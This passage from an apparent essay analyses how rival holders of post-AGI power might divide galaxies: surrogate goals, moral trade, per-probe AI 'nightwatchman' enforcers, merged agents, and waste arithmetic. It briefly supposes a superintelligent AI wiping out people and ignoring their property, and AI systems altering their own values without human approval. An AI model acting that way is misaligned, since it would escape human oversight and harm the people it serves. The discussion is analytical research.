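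The neighbour must also believe that the owner really hates the sphere, or it will go back to threatening animals. Baumann thinks an AI system might prove this by letting the other side run a faithful simulation of the system. Threatening to make the sphere should also be about as easy as threatening the original harm. If platinum were too scarce, the neighbour would have to threaten animals again, and if the sphere were too easy to make, the owner would invite more threats. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* names private information as a key obstacle, because neither side usually knows exactly how attractive each threat is to the other.

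A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk describes surrogate goals as one example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Two AI systems that have each rashly committed to demanding 60 per cent of a galaxy could benefit from such a change without agreeing on a fair division. They could keep their demands and agree only to make any clash less destructive.

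But if clashes do less damage, each party may be tempted to demand more, just as insured drivers may take more risks. Others might then refuse to take part. The agenda predicts that advanced AI systems will use such methods by default, but warns that someone could rule them out by mistake. For example, if developers forbid a system to change its values without human approval, it could not adopt a surrogate goal after a war had killed everyone who could approve the change.

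### Deals across millions of light years

Long distances make it hard to know whether a trading partner is keeping a bargain. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a hypothetical deal between Earl, who lives on Earth, and Andy, who lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will use some of his resources to create bliss, which Andy values, and Andy will run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats from the first day, Earl will create bliss for more than two million years, with nothing in return, before he can find out. Andy's other trading partners may take even longer to learn that he cheated.

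Whether the delay ruins the deal depends on how patient Andy and Earl are. Suppose each values what he gets at twice what he gives up, and news of cheating takes 2.5 million years to arrive. If Andy cares half as much about each million years as about the one before, about 82 per cent of the deal's value to him comes before Earl can react, so he does better by cheating. If he cares equally about all times and the deal could last 150 billion years, cheating would lose him nearly all of its value in exchange for a brief advantage.

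Patience doesn't help if Earl can never tell what Andy is doing. From a distance, a computer full of bliss might look exactly like one full of copies of Earl. Forethought therefore suggests sending an incorruptible AI enforcer with every probe to inspect the computers on the spot.

However, an inspector could not check whether Paul would have given up meat anyway. Ord points out that Victoria has to trust that he wouldn't have, and that even Paul may not know. Contract law can't help with this, and the question gets harder to judge the longer a deal lasts. This is one reason Ord doubts that moral trade could bring gains as vast as those of ordinary trade.

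Dividing territory should be easier to verify than exchanging services, since astronomers can eventually see who has settled a galaxy. A trade in which one party takes the Milky Way and another takes the other galaxies is therefore among the more promising, though someone must still stop a cheat who has already launched spacecraft.

### Which losses trade can undo

Another of Ord's examples shows why the timing of a deal matters. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. A bystander points out that their gifts will roughly cancel out, so they give the money to Oxfam, a charity they both support. The deal would still work if Christopher had planned to give $10,000, because they could each redirect $1,000 and he could give the other $9,000 to his campaign. But they have to make the deal before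 they pay the campaigns, because afterwards they would have no money left to redirect.

A race for space is similar. Suppose a satiable and a linear holder would burn half the distant galaxies by racing and then split the rest equally. The linear holder would be left with about 25 per cent of what it wants. Trading after the race could raise that only to about 50 per cent, because the trade would just reallocate what is left. If they made the same trade before the race, the linear holder would get almost 100 per cent.

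Trade can't bring back people who died in a war. It also does little about value displacement, because only those who survived the competition are left to trade. Someone could offer locusts some galaxies to burn in return for sparing the others, but locusts want to burn every galaxy, so the deal would only divide the territory.

Rivals may be more willing to make a deal before a race, when neither knows who will win. In March 2026 a reader commenting on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggested that the United States and China agree to build a joint superintelligence. The reader feared that if the two countries remained separate powers as they colonised space, this could lead to war, threats and a wasteful race.

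Early bargains can help even linear rivals that would have nothing to trade later. In the earlier raffle for a galaxy worth 100, each of two equal rivals could expect a net gain of only 25. If they agree beforehand to split the galaxy equally, and neither launches probes at the other's half, each gets 50.

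## Whether many values can share the future without a race

Two rivals who divide a galaxy between them before launching keep their different aims and use no resources against each other. A future's diversity depends on how many sets of values have resources behind them, while its rivalry depends on whether a party can enlarge its share by spending more against the others. Diversity and rivalry can occur in any combination.

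| | Effort does not change the shares | Effort changes the shares |
|---|---|---|
| One set of values | A single ruler fills every galaxy with the society it prefers | Two dynasties want identical societies, but each insists on ruling them, so they race |
| Many sets of values | One authority allots galaxies to a thousand ways of life | A thousand ways of life race for galaxies |

The two dynasties look almost identical, yet they would burn as much fuel competing with each other as any other two rivals, while the authority that looks after a thousand ways of life would burn none on rivalry.

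Suppose a treaty settles most of a prize V in advance and leaves only a fraction k of it open to racing. Under the raffle rule, n equal rivals then spend a total of

k × (n − 1)V / n

Two rivals for a prize of 100 spend a total of 50 if effort can win all of it, 5 if effort can win only a tenth, and nothing if effort can win none. Their spending depends on how much of the future can still be won by effort, including effort made before they sign a treaty, and not on how different they are from each other.

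### Dividing space before anyone leaves

The parties could divide the galaxies equally, auction them or draw lots. On Ord's figures, equal division among ten billion people would give each of them two galaxies. Nobody could then get a larger share by burning fuel, but they might by making more people. Someone who made nine copies of themselves before the division would collect ten shares. If everyone did so, each person and their copies would together still get two galaxies, but with ten times as many people to support. A treaty could prevent this by counting a person and their copies as one, or by using a list of those alive on some past date.

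If galaxies were auctioned, the winner's payment would go to somebody who could use it, whereas fuel burnt in a race is lost. Each galaxy would also go to whoever would give up the most for it. But if people could bid with their existing wealth, every dollar they earned before the auction could help them buy galaxies, so they would race to get rich on Earth instead. Giving everyone the same number of bidding tokens would avoid this.

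A lottery needs no money, but a single draw is a bad deal for anyone with satiable values. The holder who cared only about the Milky Way would get 98 per cent of what they wanted if given half of it, but an average of only 49.5 per cent from an even chance of the whole. The loser would also have little reason to respect the result. Drawing lots separately for each galaxy solves both problems. Ten thousand holders would get about two million galaxies each, and nearly every holder's total would be within 4,000 of that number.

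AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, includes a plan of this kind. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligent AI until 2040. Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and their coauthors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan for space is in a supplement. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept space out of the main text because they feared policymakers in Washington would balk at a discussion of which auction to use for galaxies.

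The scenario gives people claims on space that they can later sell. According to a critical blog post, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, the supplement suggests making people wait before they sell, and also considers releasing the resources gradually, with a tenth now, a tenth after a century, a tenth after a millennium and so on. That would leave time to correct mistakes, but many galaxies could move out of reach during the later waits. If each wait were ten times as long as the one before, the eighth release would come after a hundred million years, when about 2 per cent of the galaxies would be out of reach. The last would come after ten billion years, when more than four fifths would be out of reach.

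The post's main objection is that people who are rich on Earth would buy up other people's galaxies and leave a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by today's standards. A thousand galaxies could support a life roughly a thousand times as long as one galaxy could, so the sellers would give up years of life. The post compares this to Russia after communism, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and control passed to a few owners. It proposes banning sales of galaxies, as many countries forbid the sale of organs.

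One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's announcement on a forum for AI researchers, doubted there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. That seems wrong, because the price would fall until people who cared little about distant galaxies found buyers. But a ban on sales would also prevent most of the gains from moral trade. Protecting a small minimum, such as a hundredth of a galaxy each, would preserve nearly all the trade, though not the equality the post advocates.

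The scenario also includes a ban on slavery and torture everywhere, with advanced AI working out exactly what those words cover. Another commenter thought much value would still be lost in the shares of religious and other dogmatists. Someone replied that the obvious alternative was an "all out memetic war for the future", and that people who once fought over religion had done better by agreeing to live and let live. The two sides also disagreed about whether dogmas would last. Few have stayed the same for more than a few centuries, but a believer with a capable AI system could order it to keep them faithful, and this might spread as a way to show devotion.

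A more basic problem is that claims on paper may not survive at all. *On owning galaxies* argues that many of the goals a superintelligent AI might have would lead it to wipe people out, so it is naive to assume the AI would honour their property. *AI 2040* assumes that its long delay has solved this problem. Even then, someone has to stop owners from launching at their neighbours' galaxies.

### An enforcer on every probe

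The supplement suggests requiring every probe to carry a superintelligent AI that would stop the resulting colony from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought develops the idea in *A nightwatchman on every probe*. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. Forethought observes that historical empires held together when messages took up to about three months. A message to Andromeda takes ten million times as long, so any police force has to be there already.

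Nobody would launch a probe out of the solar system until people had agreed on the nightwatchman's design and rules. On arrival, the nightwatchman would make sure it stayed stronger than everyone else in the colony combined. It would watch heavy industry and any new superintelligent AI, because either might produce something able to overpower it.

The nightwatchman would then enforce a short universal code. Colonists could not take other people's property, do anything that might destroy the universe, or create suffering on a vast scale. Otherwise, they could govern themselves as they liked. They could ask the nightwatchman to enforce their contracts with people in other star systems, and it might also collect taxes for shared goods.

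The system would spread because a nightwatchman would let a probe leave only if it carried a copy of the nightwatchman and kept to whatever limits the code set on racing. Every later colony would therefore begin with the same rules as the first. However, the limits bind only colonists from Earth. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with the point that competition returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. If aliens were spreading too, colonists who kept to a speed limit to save fuel might lose galaxies to them.

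Legitimate authorities could change the rules by sending updates. If everyone voted to ban something, or a scientist discovered a new way to destroy the universe, the nightwatchmen would change what they enforced. But updates would not reach every colony. An update sent from Earth ten billion years from now would reach less than a fifth as many galaxies as one sent today could. Colonies could therefore end up under different versions of the code.

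The nightwatchmen might switch themselves off after colonists had settled every reachable star, and ideally after the galaxies had lost contact with one another, so that a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to the rest. Forethought thinks most lives might come after this point, so only a small fraction of people would live under surveillance, but this depends on earlier generations leaving most of their resources unused. Switching off would also remove the protection against extreme suffering. The owners of the Milky Way and Andromeda, which would never lose contact, could start fighting again unless defence took few resources.

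### What could go wrong with the enforcers

Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all of space and time to be well below one. With 10²² stars, each nightwatchman's chance of ever failing would have to be well below one in 10²². The majority voting that Shulman proposed for his probes could come close to this. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, seven copies would reduce the expected number of failures across all the stars to about a third, and nine would reduce it to almost nothing.

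A flaw in the design would still be in every copy. Suppose any design has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw. If every colony used the same design, the chance of losing everything would be 1 per cent. If ten regions used ten different designs, the chance that at least one was flawed would be almost 10 per cent, and one flawed region might be enough to destroy the rest. Forethought sees no way to escape this trade-off completely. One partial remedy would be to put three designs on every probe and follow the majority. The chance that two or more were flawed would be about 0.03 per cent, as long as the designers had not made the same mistake. The remedy would also depend on no one design being able to overpower the other two.

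The rules might also be bad. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress for billions of years. A code that was too narrow would leave loopholes, and if it was too easy to change, someone could rewrite it. Forethought acknowledges these risks and recommends long reflection before anyone settles on a final version. Waiting would lose very few galaxies, as long as nobody launches early.

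That condition may be the weakest part of the plan. Suppose a group secretly launches a probe at 99 per cent of light speed towards a star ten light years away, and a nightwatchman follows a year later at 99.9 per cent. The probe arrives after 10.1 years and the nightwatchman after 11, so the colony has about eleven months to arm itself or launch more probes. With a twenty-year lead, the colony might have settled a dozen more stars. Forethought accepts that early colonies might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman that came too late, and wants the system in place before anyone can launch a probe able to win a race. Nobody knows how capable such a probe would have to be. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that delaying space activity for long may require more international agreement than states can reach, because companies and armed forces have strong reasons to go ahead.

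People might reasonably object to the surveillance as well. A nightwatchman might have to inspect every large factory in its star system, and would have to stop anyone who tried to block its view. Forethought suggests watching much more closely for experiments that could destroy the universe than for unpaid taxes. Forethought would not trust any existing government with such power, and would probably oppose the plan without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code.

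### Merging into one agent

Rivals could also remove the need for a policeman by becoming a single agent. If two AI systems replaced themselves with one that pursued both their goals, it would have no reason to race against itself. The usual suggestion is to give it the goal

w · U_A + (1 − w) · U_B

where U_A and U_B measure how far the world satisfies each original system, and the weight w reflects the strength of A's position.

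Whether such an agent preserves diversity depends on how each side's value grows with resources. Suppose A wants bliss, B wants wisdom, A's weight w is 0.6, and the merged agent devotes a fraction x of its one galaxy to bliss and the rest to wisdom. If both values are logarithmic, it maximises 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x) by choosing x = 0.6, so each side's share equals its weight. If both are linear, it maximises 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), which is 0.4 + 0.2x, by choosing x = 1, so the whole galaxy goes to bliss and B gets nothing.

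B would refuse to merge on those terms. The two could instead write a 60–40 split into the agent's goal, or draw lots beforehand, with A having a 60 per cent chance of winning. If their values are linear, each would value the two options equally, but the draw would leave only one set of values in the universe. Merging therefore always removes the rivalry between those who merge, but it may also remove the diversity.

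The weights are also hard to set fairly. B gets more of the galaxy if it can persuade A that it cares twice as much as it does, so both have a reason to exaggerate, or even to alter their own values, before merging. After they merge, neither exists separately to object if w was wrong.

### Whether abundance makes agreement cheap

The engineer Eric Drexler is more optimistic. He uses the name Paretotopia for a future in which technology makes so much available that nearly everyone can be far better off than today under almost any division of it. (A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.) He argues that fighting for a larger share would then offer little compared with the gains it would put at risk.

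How far this works can be calculated for logarithmic values. Suppose two parties can each take half of T units peacefully, or one can try to take everything and risk ending up with a single unit, which it values at zero. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of ruin is below

ln 2 / ln T

The limit is 50 per cent with 4 units to divide, 10 per cent with a thousand and 5 per cent with a million. Growth therefore makes such parties more peaceful without changing what they value. But for linear values the limit stays at 50 per cent however many units there are, so growth does not restrain the holders most likely to race.

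Abundance may also arrive unevenly. Alexander, who shares Drexler's hope of a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone, gives an example in Astral Codex Ten. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, then after ten years the American economy would have grown ninefold relative to the Chinese. China would be far richer than today but nearly defenceless, and a state that foresaw this would have the motive Fearon describes for attacking early. *AI 2040* deals with this by confining the fastest growth to special zones that all the parties monitor. So even a plan that relies on abundance needs common enforcement while it arrives.

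### The contest over the first shares

All these designs need someone to set the shares, the weights or the code, and rivals may fight over those choices instead. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* reports the supplement's warning that if people expect the future to follow bargaining power, they will spend the period of rapid AI progress competing for position when they should be cooperating to reduce risk. In the raffle formula, k is zero after the treaty but may still be 1 before it.

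Such a contest would use very few resources by cosmic standards. The danger is that the rivals would give up safety to get ahead, as the teams do in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Any reward can start a contest like this. The scenario's epilogue sets aside a tenth of all resources for people who behaved altruistically, and according to the critical post, people are likely to game that rule.

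Some of the positioning for a race may already be visible. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could entrench it by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that whoever surrounds the Sun with energy collectors will control the future, so wealth on Earth matters mainly as a means to doing that. In Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how one company's rockets could give the United States about 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity, and whether it could use this to lock rivals out of space. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. Such a lead could still affect a bargain with China.

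In November 2026 President Trump proclaimed that American citizens have a right to settle the solar system under American law. Dinner's *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026) reports that the proclamation came with no new money or programmes. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming sovereignty over other planets, but it has no rule for dividing galaxies.

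Whether a leading power would accept equal shares for everyone depends on whether its values are satiable. The United States, for example, has about 4 per cent of the world's people. If it expected to win half the universe by competing, a per-person division would leave it with 92 per cent less value, assuming value rises in proportion to resources. If value instead rises with the logarithm of resources, and there are 10²² stars to divide, it would lose only about 5 per cent, because 4 per cent of the stars is still an enormous number. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* addresses the contest on Earth directly. It proposes a treaty between the United States and China, with such an enforcer as its centrepiece, to avert a race to superintelligence.

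### A singleton with a narrow remit

The nightwatchmen would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, because they would be supreme everywhere and copies that follow one code act as a single agency, even if they have no seat of government and seldom hear from one another. An agent merged from every power holder would also be a singleton. The future would remain multipolar if shares held up only because each owner could defend its own galaxy with few resources, but that defense would protect owners only after they reached their galaxies.

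Forethought and Bostrom are on opposite sides of the dispute, but both could support an order in which many values have secure shares and nobody can race. Forethought favours thousands of power holders, yet it concludes that colonists should not be entirely free to govern themselves. Bostrom argues for a singleton, but not for a uniform one. Hanson would find this order harder to accept, because the nightwatchmen would have no competitors and could stop anyone from leaving to start again without them.

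A narrow remit also leaves some rivalry in place. Owners who cannot seize territory or outrun one another could still build up weapons, make threats that fall short of the forbidden harms, or use AI systems to convert one another's populations. Each further ban would save some of that effort, but would also require closer surveillance and a longer code with more room for error.

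## How much waste would cancel the gain from many holders

If rivals never agree on rules that secure their shares, many holders will waste some resources that a sole ruler would not. They are still the better choice only if they achieve enough more with what is left to make up for the loss. Forethought's model of bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers estimates the gain from having many holders, but it includes a wasteful race only when a destroyer causes it and reduces the value of the future to zero. The calculations below apply simple arithmetic to that model to allow for partial waste. They are not published estimates.

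Bodhisattvas and rivals both want the distant galaxies, so call them contenders. Let p be the share of people who are bodhisattvas and s the share who are contenders of either kind. Everyone else is an easygoer. A sole ruler chosen at random achieves p of the possible value on average. If N holders waste a share w of everything, they achieve

(1 − w) × p/s × [1 − (1 − s)^N]

The two are equal when

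w = 1 − s / [1 − (1 − s)^N]

With very many holders, at least one of them is almost certainly a contender, so the expression in square brackets is close to 1. The break-even waste is then simply

w = 1 − s

Waste would cancel the gain from many holders if the fraction wasted equaled the share of people who are easygoers. The rarity of bodhisattvas doesn't affect this result, because p cancels out. Many holders do better only because at least one of them will want the distant galaxies.

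The table shows the largest share that the holders could waste and still match a sole ruler.

| Contenders among people (%) | 2 holders | 10 holders | 100 holders | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 90 | 99 | 99.98 |
| 10 | 47 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| 60 | 29 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row uses the earlier rates of one bodhisattva and one rival per 10,000 people. The second row uses a rate of about one person in ten with linear preferences, which is implied by Forethought's rough guess about altruists.

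If two holders waste more than half of the value, the result is worse than with one holder, because a second draw from the population can at most double the expected value. Like-minded holders count as a single draw, so the gain from ten thousand holders in ten like-minded groups is cancelled by the same share of waste as the gain from ten holders. If all ten thousand share one company's values, there is no gain, and any waste makes the result worse than with one holder. They could still waste a lot if each of them insisted on being in charge.

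### When more holders means more waste

The formula treats waste as a fixed share, but more holders usually means more contenders. Under the raffle rule, k equal contenders who each act alone waste all but 1/k of the prize. The value many holders achieve is then p/s times the average of 1/k, counting cases with no contenders as zero.

The next table keeps bodhisattvas and rivals at one in 10,000 each. In the "two blocs" column, all the bodhisattvas act together and so do all the rivals, as they might if every rival wanted space left untouched.

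| Holders | No waste (%) | Two blocs race (%) | Every contender races alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 33 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 25,000,000 | 50 | 25 | 0.01 |

If every contender races alone, the best number of holders is about 7,500, who achieve 26 per cent of the possible value. A million holders include about 200 contenders, whose racing leaves a two-hundredth of the prize. Half of that goes to bodhisattvas, which is still 25 times what a sole ruler would achieve. The advantage over a sole ruler disappears when there are about 1/s contenders, where s is the share of holders who are contenders. That takes about 1/s² holders, or 25 million in this case.

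That number falls quickly if contenders are more common. If one person in ten is a contender, 15 holders do about five times as well as a sole ruler, but the advantage disappears at slightly more than a hundred holders. Forethought's case for thousands of holders would then fail unless something limited the race.

Forming two blocs would limit the waste very well, since adding members to a bloc does no further harm. But it is not enough for the bodhisattvas alone to unite. Suppose a million holders include a hundred rivals who each want to fill space with copies of themselves. Even if the bodhisattvas act as one side, the race has 101 sides and wastes all but 1/101 of the prize. The bodhisattvas get 1/101 of what remains, which is about 0.01 per cent of the possible value and no better than a sole ruler would do.

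These results assume that contenders are equally strong, can burn as much as they like and face one another in a single raffle. If, as seems likely, colonies cannot burn even 1 per cent of a galaxy's mass while other galaxies are still within range, a million holders would achieve at least 49.5 per cent in every version of the race. The last column therefore shows what would happen if someone invented a way to burn stars quickly. It also leaves out other losses, such as the efficiency owners give up when they disperse their habitats for defence.

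### How well a sole ruler would do

Almost any amount of waste looks acceptable in the top row of the first table because the model gives a sole ruler so little credit. More generally, the break-even waste is

1 − (value under a sole ruler) / (value under many holders without waste)

If a typical sole ruler would achieve 10 per cent of the possible value and many holders would achieve 50 per cent before waste, the holders could waste 80 per cent of their value and still match the sole ruler. If the sole ruler would also achieve 50 per cent, any waste would leave the holders with less value than the sole ruler.

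One reason to expect more from a sole ruler is that people might all come to agree about what is good. If everyone would adopt the correct values after enough thought and act on them, a dictator would do as well as anyone else. Forethought found that a surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* believed something like this.

The essay itself argues against expecting people to agree on what is good. If there are objective moral truths, they would probably strike most people as strange, and people might not want to act on them or even learn them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to end up agreeing. Small differences between them may grow over time, as the distance grows between two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions. People today agree that health and wealth are good largely because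 both are useful for almost any purpose. That agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of both and must decide what to use them for.

Even a modest chance that people would converge greatly lowers the break-even waste. If that chance is 10 per cent, and the rates in the top row apply otherwise, a sole ruler would achieve 10 per cent on average and many holders 55 per cent. The break-even waste then falls from 99.98 per cent to 82 per cent. If the chance of convergence is 50 per cent, the break-even waste falls to 33 per cent.

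A ruler might also do well without having ideal values. The blog post *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* considers what someone widely regarded as a bad ruler would want if he had secure power and unlimited time to learn and think. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what a person would want on full reflection.) It argues that rulers reach the top mainly because they are competent, that much of their cruelty comes from having to hold on to power, and that the great majority of people would want a world full of flourishing beings if they were freed from that need. On this view, a ruler who hated someone might torture that person but would be unlikely to create trillions of copies to torture.

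A commenter objected that a selfish ruler might not care how many other people existed. He could store most resources to prolong his own life and keep only a small circle of people around him, who would live and die at his whim. That circle might then contain as much suffering as happiness. The post's author answered that most people want children who will have children of their own, and these descendants would eventually fill the cosmos.

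The disagreement is about what an easygoer would do with the distant galaxies. In Forethought's model, a sole easygoer achieves almost nothing. If an easygoer's descendants settled those galaxies and achieved a tenth of the possible value there, the break-even waste in the top row would be about 80 per cent. If they achieved half, it would be zero. The post doesn't estimate how much they would achieve, because it compares a bad ruler with an empty universe or one run by inhuman minds, not with many holders. Its author also thinks it is important to represent many people's values.

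### If the struggle for power favours bad people

In the model, the sole ruler is chosen at random, but somebody who seizes power is not a random person. Suppose three people in ten are bodhisattvas and three in ten are rivals, so that many holders achieve 50 per cent and the break-even waste is 40 per cent. If the struggle for sole power makes the winner only a tenth as likely to be a bodhisattva, a sole ruler achieves only 3 per cent, and the break-even waste rises to 94 per cent.

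That holds only if selection is worse for sole rulers than for members of a larger group. If the many holders also had to fight their way to power, and only 3 per cent were bodhisattvas while 57 per cent were rivals, they would achieve 5 per cent. The break-even waste would then be back at 40 per cent.

In the discussion under *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, the author guesses that Putin is roughly at the 90th percentile for evil, and is more than 90 per cent confident that Putin would not fill the universe with people to terrorise. A commenter thinks that such leaders are selected above all for callousness, and considers advanced AI in Putin's hands worse in expectation than extinction. The commenter would rather burn every galaxy than leave them to such a ruler, and on that view no amount of waste could cancel the gain from many holders. Neither has data on what people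 want after centuries of secure power.

### Wars and threats

For someone with linear values, the same formula can cover a war that might destroy everything, because a 20 per cent chance of losing everything is as bad on average as a certain loss of 20 per cent. Taken literally, the top row of the first table would imply that a 99.98 per cent chance of extinction is worth accepting to avoid a sole ruler. Most people would reject this, partly because they think a peaceful world under an easygoing ruler is worth far more than no world at all.

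The results are less alarming if the sole ruler's future is worth more. Suppose it is worth 10 per cent of what is possible, and that many holders would achieve 50 per cent but waste half of it in a race. They would be left with 25 per cent, so it would be worth accepting up to an additional 60 per cent chance of extinction to avoid a sole ruler. That is still a lot of risk, and someone who cares especially about people alive today would accept far less.

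Risk can also grow much faster than waste. If each pair of contenders has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a war that destroys everything, the 20 contenders among 100,000 holders form 190 pairs and have a 17 per cent chance of at least one such war. The 200 contenders among a million holders form 19,900 pairs, and their chance of avoiding every war is about two in a billion. Two blocs form only one pair, whatever their size. These figures probably exaggerate how quickly the danger grows, because the wars are unlikely to be independent even if every pair has some cause for conflict.

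Carrying out threats can make the future worse than an empty universe, whereas waste can at worst reduce its value to zero, so threats cannot be treated as waste. Suppose two blocs have raced and achieved 25 per cent of the possible value. If 1 per cent of all resources goes into carrying out threats, and each unit of harm cancels 25 units of good, nothing is left. If each unit cancels 30, the future's value is negative. So a future in which rivals waste almost nothing could still be worse than one under a sole ruler, unless that ruler would also cause suffering on a large scale.

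### If the correct values are satiable

If values are satiable, waste can be irrelevant even when the many holders are no better as people than a sole ruler would be. Suppose a bodhisattva can achieve nearly everything that matters with one galaxy, and one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva. A group of 100,000 holders would almost certainly include one, and a race that burnt 99 per cent of the galaxies would still leave more than enough. A sole ruler would have only a one in 10,000 chance of being a bodhisattva, so almost no amount of waste could make sole rule better.

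But if a modest future is nearly ideal, ordinary people may be able to create one without unusual values. Suppose a typical sole ruler would achieve 90 per cent of the possible value and many holders would achieve 95 per cent. Burning distant galaxies would still not matter, but an additional chance of extinction of about 5 per cent would cancel the gain. Someone with this view should worry much less about a wasteful race than about whether many holders make a deadly war more likely.

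### How this compares with published estimates

The few available estimates of waste are mostly well below the break-even figures in the first table. The commenter who thought it about 80 per cent likely that defence would take few resources put the loss from unchecked locusts at about 20 per cent. A loss of that size would cancel the gain only if a sole ruler would achieve at least 80 per cent of what many holders would achieve without waste. Two rivals who repeatedly burn half of each new prize lose close to 50 per cent, which would cancel the gain if a sole ruler would achieve half of what they would achieve without waste.

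Forethought has published estimates of the value of the future, but not separate ones for futures with a sole ruler and futures with many holders. MacAskill's guess that a surviving humanity will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of what is possible covers both. Suppose the average is 7.5 per cent, the middle of his range, and half of all surviving futures have a sole ruler and achieve 1 per cent. Futures with many holders would then achieve an average of 14 per cent, with their waste already counted. They would have to lose a further 93 per cent of that to do no better than a sole ruler. If sole rulers instead achieved 7 per cent, many holders would achieve 8 per cent, and losing a further one eighth of that would cancel their advantage.

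Forethought's series on better futures multiplies two factors, the chance of survival and the quality of the future that follows. Survival here means avoiding any future worth almost nothing, including one lost to total war. If the chance of survival is 99 per cent and a surviving future achieves only 1 per cent of its potential, the shortfall in quality is almost 10,000 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving. One of Forethought's illustrations uses less extreme figures, an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future that achieves 10 per cent of its potential. On those figures, if having many holders of power doubled what a surviving future achieved, a fall in the chance of survival to 40 per cent would cancel the gain. If it raised the achievement only from 10 to 11 per cent, a fall to about 73 per cent would cancel it.
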